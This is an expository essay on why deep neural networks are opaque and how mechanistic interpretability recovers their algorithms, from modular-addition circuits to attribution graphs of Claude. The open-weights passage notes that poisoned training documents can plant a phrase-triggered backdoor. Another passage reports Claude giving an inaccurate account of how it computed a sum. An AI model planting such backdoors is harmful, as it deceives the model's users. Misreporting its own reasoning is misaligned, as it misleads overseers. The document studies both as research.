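A program of a few hundred lines can run a language model with 70 billion weights. Reading those weights nonstop at one per second would take about 2,200 years. If the model uses every weight for each token (a word or part of a word), it performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions per token, each as simple as those in the exclusive-or network.

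Large networks are hard to understand partly because of their size, but also because their units have no obvious meaning. In the small network, the meaning of `h1` is obvious because it adds two inputs whose meaning the reader already knows. A unit deep inside a large network combines thousands of activations, each of which combines thousands of others, and training doesn't label any of them. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* argues that such models do represent their subject matter, but that the evidence gives no general reason to believe that single units, groups of units or weights each represent one aspect of it. One possible reason is that networks store features in overlapping form.

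The conclusion of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) is general, so it allows for particular units that have a clear meaning.

The parts also interact. In the exclusive-or network, turning on the first input raises the output by 1 if the second input is off and lowers it by 1 if the second is on, so the first input has no fixed effect. In a large network, the effect of each input may depend on all the others.

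### Open arithmetic, unknown algorithm

Philosophers disagree about what is opaque in a deep neural network. Raleigh and Knoks (2025) also address this question in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a point of view from which nothing is opaque, because networks are "nothing but parametrized functions" and learning is only fitting parameters to data. Duede likewise accepts that networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can inspect every weight and compute with it.

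The machine code of any compiled program specifies completely and exactly what the computer will do. But someone who has the machine code of a climate model may have no idea how the model handles clouds. Duede makes the same distinction for deep neural networks. Their mathematics is precise, but in general nobody can interpret it in terms of the subject the network models.

Creel concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency. She grants that a person with the input image and the weights could trace every unit's response in a smaller network and predict its classification, and that in this sense one can know how the code instantiates the algorithm. But that person still would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

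Her conclusion is right, but her argument for it is awkward. Elsewhere she denies that tracing gives structural transparency, but here she seems to accept that it does. By her own definitions, not knowing how much each part contributes to the result is also a lack of structural transparency. Her argument therefore shows that networks lack structural transparency at least as clearly as it shows that they lack functional transparency.

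Duede's conclusion that both are missing is more plausible than his reason, that the algorithm developed autonomously during training. A reader would understand the nine numbers of the exclusive-or network equally well whether training had produced them or a person had chosen them. Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen makes the same point with a thought experiment. A network's initial weights are random, so it is possible, though extremely unlikely, that they would exactly match those of a trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, even though one had never been trained.

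### How a network learned and what it learned

In 2022, Florian Boge argued that deep neural networks are opaque along two separate dimensions: *how* they change in response to data during training, and *what* they learn, meaning the features of the data that make their predictions succeed.

His examples of the second come from particle physics. Physicists can give a network low-level data, such as the momentum of each particle track, or high-level quantities calculated from those data, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues compared deep networks with older methods on simulated collisions. The older methods did much better with the high-level quantities than without them. The deep network beat them on low-level data alone and improved only modestly when it also received the high-level quantities, so it had apparently learned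 to compute much of the high-level information from the low-level data.

In 2018 Chang and colleagues asked which information a network was using to detect a hypothetical new particle. They reweighted the simulated collisions so that every value of the particle's mass was equally common, which meant the network could no longer use the mass to detect it, and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In one version of the physics, the network could no longer detect the particle. In another, it kept some of its ability until the researchers also removed a quantity that reflects the angles at which particles fly apart, and then it performed no better than chance.

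Chang and colleagues learned this without following the network's training or examining its weights. For the converse case, Boge cites a 2017 study in which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output as training went on. They used artificial patterns, so their results about how the network learned did not depend on what the patterns stood for. Boge takes the two studies as evidence that one can reduce either kind of ignorance without reducing the other.

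They support the distinction well, but knowing what a network learned, in Boge's sense, is not enough to know the algorithm it learned. Two networks could both rely on the mass but combine it with other information in different ways. The method also needs a list of candidate quantities to remove. Chang and colleagues had one because they had designed the simulation, but physicists looking for an unknown particle might not know which quantities to list.

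Boge also thinks that deep networks differ from all traditional models in that we don't know what they have learned. That seems too strong, because an evolved program can also exploit a pattern in its examples that its user never noticed, and Søgaard lists other machine-learning methods with much the same problem.

### Does size explain it?

Søgaard's own contribution, in 2024, was a test for the causes of opacity. He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. (He treats ignorance of how training produced the weights separately.) Researchers had blamed five properties of deep networks:

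- their size;
- their use of continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols;
- their nonlinearity, which means that the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs;
- hidden units that have no defined meaning;
- training on small batches of data, one after another.

To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone considers transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He starts with a small decision tree and a small *naive Bayes* classifier, which treats each piece of evidence as independent. Removing the property from a network would not be a fair test, because if opacity has several causes, the network will stay opaque even if that property was one of them.

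Suppose a naive Bayes classifier sorts film reviews. If "superb" occurs in 6% of favourable reviews and 2% of unfavourable ones, its presence triples the odds that a review is favourable. If "dull" occurs in 1% of favourable reviews and 4% of unfavourable ones, its presence divides the odds by four. If the classifier starts from even odds and uses only these two words, it gives a review containing both odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of being favourable.

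This classifier uses continuous quantities and a small decision tree is nonlinear, so neither property is enough to make a model opaque. Hidden quantities are not enough either, since a tree that splits on an object's mass stays easy to follow even if the program calculates the mass from volume and density. The example of the two networks that happen to be identical shows that the order of training makes no difference to how hard the finished model is to understand.

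Søgaard concludes that size, by contrast, is sufficient on its own for inference-opacity. A reader can see that eight favourable words in a review outweighed four unfavourable ones, but as reviews and vocabularies grow, such explanations become too long for anyone to hold in mind. The same happens to a decision tree with a million questions. He found no small model that was inference-opaque and proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none, though he does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

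Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives linearity a larger role. He grants that a person may be unable to take in a very large linear model all at once, but holds that it stays intelligible because one can still inspect its parts. Søgaard replies with a nonlinear rule that labels a small classifier's output "confident" if its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. This rule is easy to understand, so a model does not need to be linear to be intelligible.

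The test adds the properties one at a time, but a deep network may be opaque because it has them together. Søgaard replies to this objection that some deep networks lack one or more of the five properties, and that other methods combine size, hidden quantities and batch training but are not unusually mysterious when they are small. The exclusive-or network supports his reply. If it learned its weights from examples, it has every property on the list except size, and it is still easy to understand.

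But this answers only half of the objection. The other four properties do little harm in a small model, but they could still make a large one worse. In a naive Bayes classifier with a million words, each word still changes the odds by a fixed factor, so a reader can look up any word, sort the words by influence or group them by topic. In a network of the same size, the effect of a word may depend on all the others, so there is no fixed factor to look up.

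The large classifier also remains functionally transparent in Creel's sense. Its algorithm is to multiply the odds by one factor for each word, which can be stated in one sentence however long the table of factors is. So size can make a model inference-opaque without hiding its algorithm. Nobody has a comparably short description of the algorithm a large network uses.

### The missing descriptions

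Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, reaches a similar view by a different method. He collects statements from working scientists about what they find opaque in machine learning, such as their difficulty in predicting what a model will do. He treats these difficulties like symptoms and asks whether epistemic opacity, as Humphreys defined it, is the right diagnosis. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning but is only one cause among several. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

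"Count the inputs that are 1 and subtract 2 if both are" is a higher-level description of the nine numbers above. Without it, a reader could know all nine numbers and every calculation in the table and still find the network puzzling. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the related argument that safety requires people to know how a system's millions or billions of parameters are organised into working parts.

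Beisbart thinks that "opacity" could refer to all the scientists' difficulties or only to one central problem behind them. The narrower use is more practical because different causes have different remedies. If the only problem were the number of steps, a reader would need more time or a smaller model, but if descriptions are missing, researchers may be able to find them without shrinking the model.

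### A verdict for each kind

Large networks lack functional transparency for the algorithms they learn, except for the fragments researchers have recovered, but they have it for the training algorithm and the arithmetic of inference.

Deep neural networks also lack structural transparency, except in a shallow form. Engineers know how the layers connect and can trace any activation back to the weights and inputs that produced it. But they generally do not know what a given group of weights contributes to the model's behaviour, or what else will change if they alter it.

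Deep neural networks lack run transparency the least, because an operator with reproducible software can replay a run. Users of a closed model usually cannot do this, but only because the company holds the records.

Publishing the weights helps most with run transparency, because people can then run the model on their own machines and record what happens. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, distinguish models with published weights, such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3, from fully open ones such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also publish the training data and the software that produced the model. They argue that even full openness does not do for a language model what open source does for ordinary software. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and it has a clear link to what the program does, but weights have no such link to a model's behaviour.

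A programmer who finds a fault in open-source software can often correct a few lines and check what depends on them, but Zingg and colleagues report that there is no simple and robust way to patch a language model. Light retraining often fails to remove a behaviour reliably, and a dependable repair would probably require training the model again at great expense.

Researchers can use published weights to measure activations, change the weights and test the results, none of which is possible through a company's chat window. A malicious developer could still publish a model that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A reviewer could search ordinary source code for the line that checks for the phrase, but a file of weights has no such line. A few poisoned documents in the training data are often enough to create this behaviour.

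## Recovering the algorithm a network has learned

Researchers can sometimes work out from a network's weights which procedure the network carries out. This is called *mechanistic interpretability*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) contrasts it with input-output tools such as LIME. In Creel's terms, researchers in this field seek both functional and structural transparency. One of the clearest cases where they achieved both is a small network that does addition.

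### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and it combines attention with layers of ordinary units. Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

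The network used an input table to turn each number into a list of 128 values. It had one attention layer and one layer of 512 hidden units, and its output weights gave each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network's answer was the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too, so by then it must have been using a general rule.

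The rule they recovered has four steps:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. The network stores the angle as its cosine and sine.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
```

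3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores. This network used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The method is easy to check by hand with modulus 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, from the next, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The identities give 0.62 for the cosine of the combined angle and 0.78 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle for 1. The two angles add up to 411.4°, which is the same position on the circle as 51.4° because a full turn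 is 360°, just as 8 is equivalent to 1 in modulus 7.

The scores for all seven answers, with k = 1 and then k = 2, are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding k = 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because the two frequencies give their highest wrong-answer scores to different answers. Combining frequencies matters more with a modulus of 113, because any single frequency then gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, and a tiny arithmetic error could put one of them ahead of the right answer.

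### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. But a network might produce the same scores with a different algorithm, so the evidence from inside the network was stronger.

When the input table was broken down into waves of different frequencies, only six had any substantial size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights linking the 512 hidden units to the 113 answers were almost entirely a mixture of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

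The hidden layer also produced the combinations that the trigonometric identities require. For the cosine at k = 14, the output weights picked out 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), where a perfect match would have coefficients of equal size. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 each specialised in a single frequency, which explained over 85% of the unit's variation. Forty-four of these specialised in k = 14, and their output weights carried essentially only that frequency.

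Nanda and colleagues then changed parts of the computation and measured the *loss*, which rises when a network gives the right answer a low probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the hidden layer's activations, the network did worse than random guessing. When they replaced the activations of the 433 specialised units with values from a formula, accuracy did not change.

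The four-step rule provides functional transparency. Someone who knows it can do the sum on paper without knowing what hidden units are. Knowing that the input table holds the sines and cosines, or that 44 particular units handle k = 14, is structural transparency. An engineer who knows what those units do can predict what deleting them would disturb. The researchers gained both kinds of knowledge together, because they confirmed the rule largely by finding where the network carried out each step.

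The structural account was incomplete because the identities require multiplication, but a hidden unit can only add up weighted inputs and turn a negative sum into 0. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the earlier work described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer turns one into the other. They found an explanation for a related network, which adds modulo 59, has fixed attention and uses a variant of the method.

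In that network, each hidden unit produces a clipped wave, max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)), with a different shift φ for each unit. (A factor that depends on a − b scales all units at a given frequency equally.) The unit's output weight for the answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), which has twice the shift. Multiplying the wave by this weight gives the height of a thin rectangle, and adding up the units approximates the area under a curve. By a standard integral, that area is two-thirds of cos(w(a+b−c)), the score the method needs.

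Earlier researchers could already read every weight in such a layer and compute its output for every input, but they did not have the description of the units as rectangles under a curve. Beisbart counts the lack of this kind of higher-level description among the causes of opacity.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

An explanation can be roughly right and still leave a lot out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure how much is missing by how short a proof of the network's accuracy the explanation allows. Without any understanding of a network, one can prove its accuracy only by running it on every input. Knowing that the order of the inputs hardly matters, for instance, lets one skip most of the reorderings. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, or a proof of the same length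 that guarantees a higher accuracy.

They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks use attention to favour large numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a 9 gets about 12 times as much as a 7. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs. Three of the proofs compare as follows, with averages over the 151 networks:

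| What the proof relies on | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treating the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also using how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the longest one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof guarantees much less. The networks are as accurate as before, but the explanation cannot rule out some errors, so the proof has to allow for them.

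Part of that difference arises because a proof has to assume that everything unexplained behaves in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several of a network's matrices separately, each simplification left only a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof guaranteed nothing useful. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can say why the small errors don't accumulate.

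The measure still has an advantage over testing an explanation on examples, because the proof's guarantee covers every possible input. It therefore measures how well someone understands the algorithm and the weights that carry it out. A record of individual runs, however detailed, would not shorten the proof.

### Tracing one sum through Claude

The adding network performs only one task, but Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis still took a great deal of manual work. Large models perform many tasks and are also harder to analyze because of *superposition*, which means that they represent more concepts than they have units. Each concept is therefore spread over many units, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

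Researchers at Anthropic deal with superposition by studying a substitute network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's hidden layers using many more units, called *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

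The substitute is an approximation. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the substitute's output match the original's exactly, and they fix the attention pattern to the original's. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led to one token.

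*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses one of these graphs to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". It describes two sets of steps that run side by side. One works with rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other works with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

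To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, Claude answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The graph included steps that affect the answer, but not everything that determines the last digit.

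Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as people learn to do at school. A graph of the answer 95 in that conversation showed the same features as before, so the explanation did not describe how Claude had produced the number.

### From one run to a rule

An attribution graph describes a single run. It supplies the labels that a log of raw activations lacks, which makes the run much easier to understand than a replay alone would. But it does not show what the model would do with a different input, such as 37 + 58.

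To study addition more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues collected the features that were active on the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and examined the connections between them, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Most of these connections made sense. As with 36 + 59, many features each handled a range of sizes or a pair of final digits. Almost none represented the complete answer until the last layers. This is partial functional transparency for two-digit addition, and the algorithm is a collection of rough rules that together determine the answer.

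Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in other texts too. In one, Claude had to supply the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed to 1998. A single graph could not have shown that Claude uses the same feature for both tasks.

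It is less clear how much structural transparency this gives, because the features belong to the substitute. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. A graph can therefore describe the substitute accurately without being accurate about the original, so the experiments on Claude itself are stronger evidence than the graphs.

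Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs show which information moved from one token to another but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

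Proof length is a harder test. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to turn a similar set of features into a proof about a language model, and tries this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The errors were too large for the proof to guarantee anything about the whole model, but it gave a meaningful bound for a single hidden layer. One difficulty was that many features acted on the same unit at once, with the strongest supplying only 30% of the total on average. Training the features differently raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the model's activations, so some of the overlap came from the original training method rather than the model.

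### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to understand. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models that they had trained with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They chose simple tasks in Python code, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and removed everything the model did not need for each task. The remaining circuit was often small enough to read. In the quotation-mark circuit, a few units detect the opening mark and record its type, and attention copies that type to the place where the text ends.

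This provides functional and structural transparency for one task, and it describes the network's own weights rather than a substitute for them. It holds for any input of the relevant kind. But it covers only a tiny part of what even these models do, and they were specially trained and are not the models people use. Forcing more weights to zero also made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

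### The field in November 2026

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and open by stating that people do not understand how neural networks work. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow. They are also unsure whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for dealing with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

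Only some researchers in the field try to recover whole algorithms. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, and only the one they call ambitious has complete understanding of a network's mechanisms as its goal. Researchers with the pragmatic orientation look for interventions that make models safer, which may require much less understanding. A year earlier, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that most research covers only parts of the task, such as locating a feature or tracing one circuit.

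## Whether a network has one algorithm to be known

We can know which algorithm a system carries out only if there is a fact about which one it is. For ordinary software, the source code usually settles this. The programmer of `sum_to` named the running total `total`, and the compiler fixed where the machine stores it. A network's activations have no such names, so researchers have to propose which activations stand for which variables. With too much freedom in matching them, researchers could find any algorithm they liked.

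### A stone that adds

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any physical object carries out any computation, if we are loose enough about how we map the object's states to the computation's. When `sum_to` adds the numbers from 1 to 4, its total goes from 0 to 1, 3, 6 and 10. Suppose a stone in the sun warms from 11 °C to 15 °C. We could let 11 °C stand for a total of 0, 12 °C for 1, 13 °C for 3, 14 °C for 6 and 15 °C for 10. Each step of the loop then matches a step in the stone's warming, so the stone has apparently added the numbers.

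David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must share the computation's causal structure, including what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone changed the total from 3 to 8 halfway through the loop, the program would return 15 instead of 10. No temperature of the stone stands for a total of 8. The program also has two variables, `total` and `i`, that someone could change separately, while the stone has only its temperature.

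*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this reply. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if, under a suitable mapping between the two, changing the system's states has the same effects as making the corresponding changes in the algorithm. Researchers can rarely test this on a brain, but they can read and change any activation in a network.

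### Swapping an internal state

A mapping of this kind pairs groups of units with the variables of a proposed algorithm and specifies which activations count as which values. It is *consistent* if running a step of the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the matching step of the algorithm.

In the exclusive-or network described earlier, `h1` is the number of inputs that are 1, `h2` is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is `h1 - 2*h2`. Suppose outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and all others as 0. One proposal is that the network computes "at least one, but not both", where `h1` stands for "at least one" whenever it is above 0 and `h2` stands for "both". A rival proposal is that `h1` already contains the answer, with 1 meaning yes and 0 or 2 meaning no, and that the output copies this answer. Both mappings are consistent on the network's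 four ordinary runs.

An *interchange intervention* distinguishes the two algorithms. A researcher records an internal state during a run on one input, puts it into a run on another input, does the same with the matching variable in the algorithm, and compares the outputs. For example, `h1` is 2 when both inputs are 1. Putting that 2 into the run on inputs 0 and 1 makes the network return 2, which counts as 1. "At least one, but not both" predicts this. The rival predicts 0, because in that algorithm an `h1` of 2 means no. Across the 16 possible pairs of runs, the rival correctly predicts the result of swapping `h1` in 11, and "at least one, but not both" does so in all 16. Researchers call the proportion of correct predictions *interchange intervention accuracy*.

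### Thousands of readings of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether only one explanation passes such tests, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two ways.

The circuit-first search ran every possible part of the network as if it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. It then tried to match each unit in a circuit to a logic gate, counting activations above some threshold as 1 and the rest as 0, and kept every consistent reading. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all.

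The algorithm-first search tested only two ways of building exclusive-or from simpler gates, looking for units where interchange interventions gave perfect agreement. Both algorithms fitted the network, in 159 different places in total.

The numbers varied widely from one network to another. Across networks of this size, each trained on a single logic gate, the averages were:

| Search | What it found per network | Total explanations |
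|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 52.3 circuits, with about 2,270 readings each | 107,000 |
| Algorithm-first | 2.7 algorithms, in about 2.8 places each | 9.9 |

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm in one place, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

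The circuit-first totals are so large partly because consistency is a weak test. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another exclusive-or network. In some of them, a unit in the second layer receives one signal meaning "not both" and another meaning "neither". The unit could be computing OR from the two signals or copying "not both". The two readings give different outputs only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which never happens in an ordinary run. An interchange intervention could produce that combination by putting the "neither" signal from a run on 0 and 0 into a run on 1 and 1. Until someone does this, choosing between the readings is like choosing labels for the stone, because they differ only in what would have happened under conditions that never occurred.

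Some of the algorithm-first results also differ less than the count suggests. In that second network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed the test, in 12 places altogether. But two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", use the same units and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0. The other two are related in the same way, and both add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. Ignoring swapped labels leaves two algorithms in six places, which is still more than the one algorithm the test was supposed to identify. Some of the remaining choice exists because either of two units in the network can stand for "at least one".

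### When the mapping does the computing

The mappings in these searches were simple thresholds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output.

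If a layer's state identifies the input, such a mapping can compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can select whichever network state leads to the output that the algorithm requires. The mapping then does the computing, as the labels did for the stone. But this mapping passes the kind of test that the stone fails, so Chalmers's requirement is not enough without some limit on the mapping.

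Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia language models of several sizes. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the correct continuation is the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. When the mapping was itself a neural network, the algorithm fitted models with random, untrained weights almost perfectly, although those models could not do the task at all.

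Linear mappings, which in this experiment did little more than rotate the space of activations, gave more sensible results. In a model with 410 million weights, their fit improved roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only by the end of training. When Sutter and colleagues tested one of the flexible mappings on names that were not in the examples used to fit it, its accuracy was low.

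### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also learn different methods from the same data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some seemed to add angles on a circle, the method Nanda and colleagues had recovered. Zhong and colleagues call this method the *clock* and the method used by the others the *pizza*.

In the pizza method, the network places both numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and takes the point halfway between them. For 1 and 3, this point lies towards 2. For 7 and 9, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of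 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

This weakness helped Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart. In a pizza network, the score for the right answer falls as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, but in a clock network it should not depend on the distance between them. When they isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

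Which method a network learned depended largely on its attention. Networks with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza method, and those with ordinary attention the clock method. Between these two settings, networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other, at a point that depended on the network's width. Some networks may have combined the two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods used by the rest largely unexplained.

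Two equally accurate networks may therefore add in different ways, but this is no reason to doubt that each has its own method.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. In it, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies picks out the right one. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, which is the same algorithm whether the program stores its data in a linked list or a queue.

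Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They trained hundreds of networks and also examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. That network has the same midpoint pattern as a pizza network just before its hidden units apply their rule. If they are right, the account of how such networks combine the two angles needs correcting.

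More measurements can settle whether a network adds angles or takes midpoints. Whether two methods that differ in that step count as one algorithm is a separate question, which depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" is meant to include. Creel's phrase "high-level rules" does not specify how much.

### When two explanations are the same

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest defining two explanations as equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks. Their test does not require knowing the explanations. To compare networks A and B, they make variants of A by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If B resembles A at least as closely as A's own variants do, A and B probably share an explanation.

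They checked this on transformers that they had programmed by hand to decide, using six different methods, whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list and two count duplicates. The test distinguished all six, and its scores also reflected the division between sorting and counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting.

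Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the recipient-naming task. In a later test on that task, average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. A researcher might therefore study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

The test does not provide functional transparency by itself, since someone can learn that two networks share an algorithm without learning what the algorithm is. It also requires judging beforehand which parts of a network are irrelevant, and the many valid circuits that Méloux and colleagues found make that judgement less secure. Sun and Toneva add in a footnote that equivalence depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that a definition without one leads to pathological results.

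### What would count as knowing the algorithm

One response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities and make the same predictions. In the exclusive-or network, "count the inputs that are 1 and subtract 2 if both are" and "at least one, but not both" are both correct, though the first is more detailed. If knowing any correct algorithm is enough, functional opacity is easier to remove than Creel's reference to knowing *which* algorithm suggests. But when two explanations predict different results for the same swap, at least one is wrong, and accepting both does not reduce the opacity.

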